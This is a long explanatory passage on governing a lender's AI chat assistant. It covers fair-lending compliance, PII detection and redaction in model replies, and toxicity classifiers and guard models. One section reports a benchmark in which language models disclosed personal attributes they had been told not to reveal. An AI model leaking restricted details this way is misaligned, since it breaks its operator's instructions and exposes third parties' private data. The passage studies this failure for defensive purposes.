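American lenders had dealt with these questions for decades before the 2026 rule. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people about that experience, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for complying with them.

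These teams usually rank models by risk first, so that models that approve or price loans get the closest examination. They review a model's inputs, sometimes sorting them into lists of red (banned), yellow (needs more analysis) and green (clearly linked to repayment). For the riskiest models, they then compare results between groups, using measures such as the ratio of approval rates or the difference in average scores. Where they have no record of race, many teams estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method that the CFPB described in a white paper.

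The standards vary widely. One lender compared a model's predictions for each group with that group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if it did not worsen the disparity between groups. A model that reproduced biased default records would meet that standard.

If a team finds a problem, it looks for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining. This takes little effort, but it can easily miss a disparity that several inputs produce together. A few lenders build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% or 2% of the best.

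Business managers, rather than the fairness team, usually decide whether to use the alternative, and many accept almost no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard measure of how well a model separates good payers from defaulters, because their original model scored 0.50. That is a loss of 2%, yet the same interviewee said lenders let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% through ordinary drift before retraining it. The invented lender could avoid this inconsistency by setting one tolerance for both purposes before anyone sees a candidate model.

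Fear of disparate treatment also leads many lenders to keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models. Some withhold the test results too, so an engineer might learn only that the model failed and needs to change. One lender gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could in effect infer the demographic data from the results. The retraining loop would need a similar arrangement, with one team running the monitor and another receiving enough information to repair the model.

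Interviewees gave supervisors most of the credit for this. The EEOC mostly waits for a worker to complain, but financial regulators can examine a lender without a complaint. One lawyer worried more about an unpleasant examination than about lawsuits, and said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But lenders tested mainly for race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that, so a gap between age groups could go unnoticed.

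People who run compliance programmes have some reason to stress the importance of regulators, and Black and colleagues found many of their interviewees through professional contacts. Still, the engineers, lawyers and vendors largely agreed that regulators matter. If they are right, testing should now decline, because a 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the regulator of national banks dropped disparate impact from its examinations that July. The interviews describe the system before the CFPB's rule changed it.

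### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. A company that develops such a system must examine the training data for bias, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. A lender must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and monitor it while it is in use. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so the 5-point limit would be the lender's own choice in the EU too.

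The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender has to check the official text for the date that now applies before planning around either.

European data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission does not allow a lender to use ethnicity when deciding an application. Sex and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so a lender can monitor gaps between sexes or age groups under the ordinary data protection rules.

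The rate cap is easier to defend under European law than under American law. A Consumer Credit Directive that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026 bans discrimination in access to credit, including by age, but allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The lender would need evidence for its choice of 25, such as a survey showing that younger customers underestimate the interest they will pay. National laws may add their own conditions. Different terms based on sex are much harder to justify. In 2011 the EU's highest court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different prices, even where statistics supported the difference.

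The cap is easiest to defend in the United Kingdom. The Equality Act 2010 bans age discrimination against adults who use services, but financial services have had an exemption since 2012. A lender that considers age when assessing risk must use relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on. It can offer a discount to every borrower under 25 without making such an assessment.

The exemption doesn't cover sex. A lender whose shield refused a man to balance the figures would be directly discriminating against him, and British law generally allows no business justification for that. The law does allow proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged group, but a lender would struggle to show that refusing creditworthy men counted as such a step. A British lender whose neutral income requirement excludes more women than men also has to show that the requirement is a proportionate way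 to achieve a legitimate aim, so its gap monitor gives it early warning of possible claims.

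## Removing personal data from a language model's output

The lender's third policy bans PII and toxic language from chat replies. Toxic language needs its own classifiers because it is seldom confined to a single word or number. For PII, the serving layer must find the personal details in a drafted reply and decide which ones the customer may see.

Personal details can get into a reply in four ways. The customer may type them, such as a sister's phone number, and the assistant may repeat them. A search of the lender's files may return a letter that names someone else. A tool (a program the assistant can call) may return a whole account record when the customer asked only for the balance, or a stranger's record after one wrong digit. The language model may reproduce details from its training data.

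The serving layer handles the customer's message, the documents and the tool results, so it can list the names and numbers in them and search the reply for exact copies. It has no such list for the training data, and a model can also invent a phone number that happens to belong to someone. In both cases the lender needs a detector that recognises personal data by its form or context.

### From patterns to language models

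The simplest detector is a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. For example, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens, the format of a US social security number. Patterns are fast, and an engineer can read exactly what they match, but they also match harmless text. *PII, PHI Masking*, the documentation for the language-model gateway LiteLLM, includes an example that labels a postcode as a US driving licence. LiteLLM gets its labels from Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding PII.

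A checksum can rule out some false matches. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the toolkit looks for card numbers of 12 to 19 digits and then applies one. Most card numbers pass the Luhn check, which works as follows:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

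The test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 passes the Luhn check. Doubling every second digit from the right turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the Luhn check, the checksum used for card numbers, so the check removes roughly 90% of false matches on random numbers. But a single wrong digit always makes a valid card number fail. If the assistant misquotes one digit of a real card number, the filter will let the whole number through, including the 15 correct digits. A lender whose assistant never needs to send a 16-digit number could mask all of them.

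Engineers should also choose their test data carefully. LiteLLM uses this same card number to demonstrate masking, but Microsoft's *Credit card number* explains that a detector in another of the company's products ignores numbers reserved for testing. An engineer who tried this number there could wrongly conclude that the detector was broken.

Because names have no fixed form, Presidio finds them with a named-entity recogniser, a model trained on labelled text to mark names by their context. Small changes in the text can change its results. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, give examples, based on real failures, in which Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but misses it in "hey olivia".

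A token classifier extends this approach to other kinds of PII. It labels each token (a word or part of a word), for example as part of a phone number, part of an address or ordinary text.

The most flexible detector is a general language model prompted with a definition of PII and told to list any in the text. Such a model can fail, for example by refusing to process a sensitive text. To clean a data set before release, *StreamProfileBench* (2026) therefore also ran patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and ID numbers over every record. The model was prompted only to list what it found, so it had no chance to rewrite the rest of the text.

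Language models are also much slower. *PRISM* (2026) reports 2 to 4 milliseconds per task for pattern filters, about 14 milliseconds for Presidio, and a mean of more than 1,800 seconds for a language model acting as judge. The last figure is probably in milliseconds, since half an hour per task is hard to believe. A mean of roughly 1.8 seconds would also be close to the 1.3 seconds in *VeriWeave Govern*'s trials.

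### The OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token classifier that anyone can download, run and modify. Its model card describes how it works and where it fails (OpenAI, 2026). It began as a small language model that predicted each token from the ones before it. OpenAI then replaced the output layer with one that labels tokens, and let the model use the text on both sides of each token. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, but only about 50 million are active at a time, so it can run on a laptop. A lender could run it without sending customers' text to another company.

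The model looks for eight categories of PII: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside and end of an item, and items of a single token. One more label marks ordinary text, for a total of 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels.

The software then chooses the highest-scoring permitted sequence of labels for the whole text. Suppose that in "12 3rd St." the model gives "12" a 90% chance of beginning an address, "3rd" a 45% chance of being inside one and a 55% chance of being ordinary text, and "St." a 90% chance of ending one. Choosing the most likely label for each token would leave "3rd" visible, but ordinary text isn't permitted between the beginning and end of an address. Of the permitted sequences, "begin, inside, end" scores 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.36, while labeling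 all three tokens as ordinary text scores 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.006. The software therefore masks the whole address.

Six settings adjust the balance between recall and precision by giving more weight to some transitions between labels. If the model assigns an unusual surname a 40% chance of being a name and a 60% chance of being ordinary text, the software leaves it visible. Doubling the weight on starting a name changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.6, so the software masks the surname. This setting also masks harmless words with the same scores.

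The table gives OpenAI's results, counted by token.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k, synthetic text in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Passwords and keys in program code | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| Legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| The same questions, after training on 10% of that data set | 96.3% | 96.0% |

The 41.4% comes partly from a difference in policy. That data set labels as PII only the details of the person asking, while the filter also marks other people's. A user can't change the filter's definitions while it runs, so a lender with a different policy has to train it further.

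OpenAI also tested how much the filter depends on clues, using simple English sentences such as "This is my home landline number" followed by the number. The table gives the filter's recall.

| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Account number | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

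An email address is recognisable by itself, but a date without context could refer to anything. The 41% for addresses is hard to reconcile with the 98% overall recall on the first benchmark, and OpenAI doesn't explain it. A lender should test the filter separately on addresses before relying on it to remove them.

The filter also missed some disguised personal details. Recall was 67% when the digits were spelled out as words and 63% when the text had unusual spacing. In another test, an early message used "marigold" to mean "account number", and a later one labelled the number only with that word. The filter missed the number more often when the two messages were further apart.

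OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and recommends keeping human review in sensitive fields, including finance. It also warns that the filter may mask too much. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks the names, email address and phone number in a business email, but also a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anyone.

### Merging finds and choosing placeholders

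A serving layer that runs several detectors often gets overlapping results. In "12 Smith Street", a pattern may match the whole address while a name recogniser finds only "Smith". If the software replaced the name first, the address pattern would no longer match, and the house number and "Street" would stay visible. *StreamProfileBench* avoids this by replacing the longest items first.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, sort detected items by where they start and skip any that overlaps one already accepted, which can leave part of an item visible. A recogniser sometimes extended a name into the address on the next line. If it marked "Andre Kowalczyk 4521" as a name, the software would skip the overlapping address "4521 Maple Ave" and leave "Maple Ave" in the text. They fixed this fault by ending every name at the line break. A more general fix is to mask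 every character that any detector has marked.

The software then has to replace the text it removed. If it writes "[REDACTED]" everywhere, a reader cannot tell whether two redactions refer to the same person. Yashwant and colleagues use numbered placeholders, so "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" and "Andre Kowalczyk" both become [PERSON_1] and someone else becomes [PERSON_3]. However, "Andre" alone becomes [PERSON_2], which makes one man appear to be two.

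When user identifiers must stay consistent across many records, *StreamProfileBench* computes a code from each identifier and a secret value. Without the secret, an outsider could compute the code for every possible identifier and look for matches. Ten-digit phone numbers, for example, would produce at most 10 billion codes, few enough for a computer to compute them all.

Placeholders can also keep personal data from the supplier of a rented language model. The serving layer replaces the customer's name before the call and restores it in the reply. LiteLLM offers this, but according to its documentation, the setting only restores the originals. Scanning the reply for other PII requires a separate setting. For each kind of PII, the lender can choose whether the gateway masks the item or blocks the message. If the lender masks its logs too, it may remove details that its fairness monitor needs.

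### Holding back streamed text

Chat assistants usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out that users can therefore read part of a reply before any software has checked it.

Suppliers have chosen different defaults. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's service by default scans each piece of a reply before sending it. A faster mode sends each piece first and scans in the background, but it cannot mask personal data. The tool in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* checks replies in pieces of 200 tokens and by default sends each piece before checking it. If a check fails, the reply stops with an error message, but the customer has already received the text that failed. A lender using this tool to keep personal data out of replies would need to change the default.

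Checking each piece of output before sending it can still leak personal data that is split between two pieces. Suppose one piece ends with "123-45-" and the next begins with "6789". The first piece passes because it contains no complete social security number. NVIDIA's tool includes the last 50 tokens of each piece in the next check, so the second check covers the whole number, but by then the customer has already received the first five digits.

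Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026), a software company's record of a design decision, solves this by holding back the most recent text. As each new piece arrives, the software masks personal data in the accumulated text and sends all but the last 128 bytes, or about 20 English words. It sends the rest when the reply ends.

The software has to check the original text, not the redacted version, each time more text arrives. Suppose the secret key "sk-abcdef0123456789" arrives in two pieces. If the software had already replaced the first half with "sk-\*\*\*", adding the second half would produce "sk-\*\*\*3456789". The pattern for keys doesn't allow asterisks, so the remaining digits would appear in the output.

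Netresearch acknowledges that part of an unusually long identifier can still leak. The software also can't block a whole reply once it has sent the beginning.

A short delay works better for patterns than for detectors that depend on context. Privacy Filter found 57% of phone numbers when the clue came after the number and 32% when there was no clue, so releasing a number before the clue arrives could lose much of the clue's benefit. The invented lender's replies are short. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 150-token reply takes three seconds, and the serving layer can wait for all of it.

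### Why one study finds 100% and another finds 20%

Yashwant and colleagues compared four designs on 100 synthetic US resumes. Each resume contained nine pieces of PII that counted towards the score.

| Design | PII caught | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Patterns and a name recogniser | 100% | 13.48 ms |
| Patterns and Presidio's name detection | 100% | 30.23 ms |
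| Presidio, with some added patterns | 100% | 37.59 ms |

None of the designs masked any of the 600 business terms that had to stay unmasked. The language model call that followed took about nine seconds, so 13 milliseconds hardly matter.

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records, 40 in each of 25 languages. They report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one score:

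F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A detector scores 1 if it finds everything and raises no false alarms. The last column gives the recall on the most sensitive data, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a small model that marks spans of text | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
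| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio caught everything in the resumes and very little in REDACT, mainly because the resumes were far easier. They were all in English, with the same layout and US formats, and their only personal data was names, contact details and dates of birth. REDACT covers 51 types of PII, and Presidio found almost nothing for many of them. REDACT also includes partial forms, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2% of these, while the two language models found 78% and 84%.

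The resume study also gave its detectors a lot of help. The software received each resume owner's name in advance and searched for it directly. Presidio received extra patterns for street addresses, postcodes and dates of birth. The recogniser had labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so a list of exceptions stopped it from masking the word there.

Patterns missed only the referee's name in each resume, and the software that generated the resumes drew these names from a list of five. The test therefore gives little evidence of the name recogniser's value, since its advantage over patterns comes from finding five names. Patterns scored 88.9% because they caught eight items out of nine. If every resume had a second referee, the same patterns would catch nine items out of eleven, or 82%.

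REDACT's text is also synthetic, and Vats and colleagues suggest that it may state a person's religion or illness more plainly than real text would, which would inflate the language models' scores. REDACT also counts already-masked text, such as "[NAME]", as an item to find, so some of Presidio's misses would do no harm. Still, a lender with customers who write in several languages has good reason to prefer REDACT's ranking to the resume study's perfect scores.

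Neither ranking is enough to choose a detector for a chat assistant. Yashwant and colleagues mask prompts sent to a language model, not replies sent to a person. The known person's name is the first thing to remove from a prompt, but in a reply that person is usually the customer, who is allowed to see it.

The two uses also require different responses to a failure. If the name recogniser fails to load, Yashwant and colleagues recommend continuing with patterns alone, because losing some names is better than losing everything. A lender that has promised to send no PII should send its stock reply instead.

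The lender's best evidence would be a sample of its own replies in which people have marked the PII. The sample has to be large, because a detector that misses none of 100 true cases could still have a real miss rate as high as 3%.

### Masking too much

A filter that masks every number would have excellent recall but make the assistant useless. Zhou and colleagues studied this problem in 1,000 online mathematics tutoring sessions, where people talk mostly about numbers. Presidio labelled 3,386 harmless expressions as dates, while the reference labels contained only three real dates. Overall, only a quarter of Presidio's detections were correct, and its F1 was 0.379.

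The best language model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.821 when its prompt indicated which messages were mathematical, and raised 16 false alarms for dates. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to prompts that explain the context, but the same model scored 0.818 with a basic prompt, so nearly all of the improvement came from using a language model. A language model also helped produce the reference labels, which may have favoured this kind of detector.

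Masking more text did not catch more of the real PII. Presidio caught 75% of it and Gemini 76%. The tutoring company's own system, built on Presidio, had missed names in 159 messages.

A lender's chat also contains many numbers, including some that customers need. A filter that masks every date would hide when a payment is due, as in "Your payment of $550 is due on [DATE]". The lender could switch off general date detection and mask a date only when it follows words such as "date of birth", as the resume study's pattern does.

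Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, penalise unnecessary masking directly. They marked up 200 documents, about half from real sources, and divided the sensitive items into two classes. Mandatory items, such as passwords, need masking everywhere. Whether contextual items need masking depends on who holds the document and why. The score is the number of mandatory items masked, divided by the total mandatory items plus penalties. If a document has ten mandatory items, and a detector masks nine of them and three harmless phrases, it scores 9 / (10 + 3), or 0.69.

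Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on average, and the best group, large language models using file-editing tools, scored 0.71. Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to mask parts of the documents. The participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some masked nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. More accurate detection can't resolve this disagreement, because people found the same items but made different choices about whether to mask them.

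### A customer's own address

The lender has to decide whether to remove each personal detail that a detector finds. When a customer asks where the lender will send her new card, the assistant should give her address, but it should not give that address to anyone else. The text is identical in both cases, so a detector that examines only the text cannot tell them apart.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether one party may disclose information to another depends on the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

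To apply this, the serving layer must identify the owner of the detail it has found and the recipient of the reply. The login identifies the recipient. To identify the owner, the serving layer can keep a list of every value its tools returned for this reply, with the customer number of the record each value came from. When the detector finds "14 Elm Street", the serving layer looks it up in the list and sends the result to the policy engine.

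```rego
package chat.disclosure

own_details := {"name", "address", "email", "phone"}

default verdict := "mask"

verdict := "show" if {
    input.login_verified == true
    input.item.owner == input.recipient
    input.item.kind in own_details
}
```

If customer 1042 has logged in and the address comes from record 1042, the serving layer shows it. If the address comes from record 2077, or the software can't find it in the list, the serving layer masks it by default. Social security numbers are not among the permitted details, so the assistant never displays them, even to their owner. This limits the damage if someone else picks up a customer's unlocked phone.

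The rule needs refinement in practice. The assistant may write "14 Elm St." when the record has "14 Elm Street", so the software should convert both to one form before comparing them. A joint loan has two owners, so the rule has to account for both. The rule would mask the lender's phone number, which belongs to no customer, unless the lender adds an exception.

Keeping a value's source also helps when two people's details are easy to confuse. Suppose a couple with a joint loan separate, and one of them registers a new address in a personal record. A filter that allowed any address connected with the loan could reveal the new address to the other. A filter that checks the source would mask it, because the address belongs to someone other than the recipient.

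The lender can prevent many such disclosures earlier by making the account tool accept requests only for the logged-in customer's own record. The assistant then never receives another customer's address from the tool. The tool can enforce this exactly by comparing two customer numbers, without recognising PII in text. The filter remains useful for catching personal data that comes from documents, training data or mistakes in the tool.

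### When harmless details identify someone

Suppose an assistant with access to other customers' records tells someone that "a 31-year-old midwife in Millbrook" has fallen behind on her loan. The sentence contains no name, identifying number or address, but her neighbours would recognise her from it. If the lender has 200,000 customers and one in 500 lives in Millbrook, 400 customers live there. If one in 40 of them is 31, ten remain. If one in 200 customers is a midwife, the expected number of midwives among those ten is 0.05, so there is almost certainly no second customer who fits the description.

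The rule above examines one item at a time, so it misses cases where an age, a job and a town can together identify someone. A detector could mask every age, job and town, but the assistant would then struggle to discuss most loans.

A reply can reveal even a single personal attribute without stating it. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) gave 11 language models synthetic personal profiles and told them how precisely they could reveal a given detail. For example, a model might be allowed to mention someone's country but not their state or city. The models broke the limit in 10% of cases when one language model judged the replies and 14% when another did.

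Under the first judge, 62% of these violations revealed more than the limit allowed without giving the exact value, for example by giving "California" for someone from San Francisco. In 82% of the violations, a reader would have to infer the detail from other facts. The model was instructed not to reveal the occupation in one special-education teacher's profile, but it wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs". A search for the private value and its common alternatives missed more than 80% of the violations.

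The task affected the result more than the choice of model did. Under a complete ban on revealing someone's occupation, the models still revealed it in 0.2% of replies that recommended productivity habits and 68.7% of replies that described the person's professional background. A lender should therefore avoid giving its assistant tasks that contradict the privacy rule.

Fujita and colleagues also tested loan advice that did not require the person's age, race or ethnicity. The models exposed the attribute in 34.6% of replies. A customer reading the reply already knows this information, but the same advice written for a loan officer may introduce a protected attribute into the decision.

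Using another language model to catch such disclosures would help only partly. On 289 human-labelled replies, Fujita and colleagues' judging method reached an F1 of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the exact search. Their method also had a map of how cities, states and countries fit together, and a lender would have to build a similar map for every kind of detail it wanted to protect. They tested one attribute at a time, so they did not measure how often models identify someone through a combination of attributes.

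When the lender's customers use the assistant, the restricted account tool prevents most of these disclosures, because an assistant without the midwife's record cannot describe her. Staff who use an assistant to study many accounts need a different rule, such as reporting only on groups of at least ten people. But two answers that each follow this rule can still reveal one person's debt. If 11 borrowers in Millbrook owe $5,000 on average, and the ten who are not midwives owe $4,900 on average, the midwife owes 11 × $5,000 − 10 × $4,900 = $6,000. To prevent this, the software would have to compare every new question with the earlier ones.

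## Blocking toxic language in a language model's output

The lender's third policy also bans toxic language from chat replies. Suppose a customer who has missed two payments asks for more time, and the assistant drafts, "Maybe you should have thought of that before you borrowed money you can't repay." Many customers would find this insulting, but a list of forbidden words would miss it because it contains no slur or swear word. To catch it, the lender needs a classifier trained on people's judgements of what is insulting.

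### How ratings become a label

Suppose ten people rate the draft and six of them call it toxic. Under a majority vote, the draft gets the label 1 (toxic), the same as a threat that all ten found toxic. A label of 0.6 would preserve the disagreement. In another group of ten, only four might have called the draft toxic, which would reverse the majority label. Raters' own identities have a statistically significant effect on how they label comments about identity, according to the research list of Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service.

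Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Perspective's public definition of toxicity covers comments that are both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the instructions to raters treated either condition as enough. A rude comment that was unlikely to drive anyone out could therefore count as toxic in the training data but not under the public definition.

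Language models now do some of this rating. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the AI company Reflection, trained partly on 60,361 records labelled by a jury of language models. The jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83% of the replies checked. A classifier that copied the jury perfectly would still differ from the human majority on about one reply in six.

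### How text becomes a score

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers. A classifier multiplies each number in such a list by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. Iris Content Guard calculates 14 of these scores at once, one for each category of harm, and by default flags a reply if any reaches 0.5.

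The probability that a reply with a score of 0.9 is toxic depends on how common toxic replies are, and it can be far below 90%. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 90% of the comments with a score of 0.9 in such a collection are toxic. A toxic comment is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. If only one in 1,000 of the lender's replies is toxic, the odds that a reply with the same score is toxic are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

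### Block, rewrite, regenerate or refer

The serving layer compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. It can block the draft and send a stock reply, which is quick and safe but leaves the customer's question unanswered. It can have a language model rewrite the draft more politely, but the rewrite might change a payment date, so the serving layer has to check the facts as well as the tone. It can also send the draft to a member of staff, which makes the customer wait.

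Regenerating a flagged reply gives toxic drafts more chances to get past the filter. Suppose a hostile customer provokes the assistant until half its drafts are toxic. The filter catches 90% of toxic drafts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the lender replaces every flagged draft with the stock reply, this customer gets a toxic reply 5% of the time. If the serving layer regenerates until a draft passes, the rate is 9%. If it allows one new draft before sending the stock reply, the rate is about 7%.

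### Why most blocks can be wrong

When one reply in 100 contained PII, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate was correct in about 48% of its alarms. Toxic replies may be rarer. If only 100 of 100,000 replies are toxic, a filter with the same error rates blocks 90 of them and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 blocks are correct.

In general, if a share π of replies is toxic, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false positive rate,

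precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

For half the blocks to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

Published test scores can hide this problem because test sets contain far more harmful text than a lender's chats. In Ovalle and colleagues' main test, 24% of the replies were harmful. Judging by their figures, Iris Content Guard caught about 95% of these, and about 84% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates on the lender's 100,000 replies, it would catch 95 toxic replies and block almost 5,800 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks would be correct. The lender's actual results should be better, because the test deliberately included harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and most questions about loan payments are easier to classify.

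### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A filter whose blocks are mostly wrong can still be worth using. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is toxic, *M* the cost of delivering a toxic reply and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*)

Suppose a wrongly blocked reply costs the lender $2, because some customers then phone the call centre, and a toxic reply costs $200 in complaints and lost business. The lender should then block any draft with more than about a 1% chance of being toxic. The filter above would cost about $2,000 in wrong blocks and prevent $18,000 of harm.

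The formula needs a true probability, which few classifiers provide. A lender can instead test several thresholds on its own labelled replies and add up the costs at each one. The table shows the results for an invented filter and 100,000 replies, 100 of them toxic.

| Threshold | Toxic replies delivered | Harmless replies blocked | Total cost if a toxic reply costs $200 | Total cost if it costs $50 |
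|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3,996 | $8,592 | $8,142 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 999 | $3,998 | $2,498 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 100 | $5,200 | $1,450 |

The best threshold is 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so the credit committee has to decide how bad a toxic reply is before an engineer can choose the threshold. Ovalle and colleagues recommend treating their default of 0.5 as a starting point and choosing thresholds using a labelled sample of one's own conversations.

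Referring drafts to staff adds a second threshold. If a staff member can check a draft for $1 and always judges correctly, referring it is cheaper than delivering it when *p* is above 0.5%, and cheaper than blocking it when *p* is below 50%. The lender would then block only drafts that are more likely toxic than not.

Toxic replies that the filter missed are hard to count. At a threshold of 0.7, there are ten among 98,911 delivered replies, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. The lender can find more by sampling heavily among replies that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to represent all replies. People who disguise forbidden content can lower any filter's recall, so recall measured on ordinary text is a best case.

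### Small classifiers, fixed categories and written policies

The simplest filters are small classifiers trained for one task. Detoxify, a free alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A lender could run Detoxify cheaply but would have to retrain it to add a new rule.

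A guard model is usually a language model trained to classify another model's inputs or outputs as acceptable or not. Many guard models have fixed categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe using its own list of harms. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard keeps this list even when a prompt supplies a different policy. Meta's Llama Guard 4 also has built-in categories, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a setting that replaces them with the user's own.

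Other guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, take a written policy as part of their input. The lender could write, "Do not belittle a customer for being in debt," and change the rule the next day without retraining the model. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for uses where a label with an explanation matters more than speed.

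This flexibility reduces accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3% of test items correctly when it received several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy, so its accuracy on individual policies could be much higher. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 93% accuracy on each would give about the same result. The report also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

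Ovalle and colleagues compared all these kinds of guard, along with general language models given the policy in a prompt. The table shows their results on 4,338 replies. F1 combines precision and recall, and the compute figures are averages over requests and replies, relative to Iris Content Guard.

| Model | How it gets its policy | F1 | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies caught with at most 5% false alarms | Computing cost |
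|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Training | 89.0% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | Training | 73.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 2.8 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Prompt | 71.0% | 4.5% | 65.7% | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Prompt | 67.9% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, a general model | Prompt | 81.3% | 11.0% | 48.3% | 10.0 |

GLM-5.3-Flash has the second-best F1 but catches fewer than half the harmful replies when false alarms are capped at 5%. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, so a threshold strict enough to remove their false alarms also removes many correct detections. More reasoning can make this worse. Under the same cap, Qwen3.8-27B, another general model, caught 57.2% of harmful replies with little reasoning and 39.5% with a lot.

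Iris Content Guard had an advantage because its developers wrote both the policy and the test. On public tests that the developers filtered to match their policy, the best general models scored slightly higher than Iris Content Guard but needed several times as much computing.

Qwen3Guard did far better in an independent comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested guards on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless replies. Qwen3Guard caught 95.8% of the harmful replies and raised no false alarms. The two results probably differ because *BELLS-O* left out borderline cases. Zero false alarms in 300 replies is also consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, at which the guard would wrongly block 999 of the lender's 100,000 replies.

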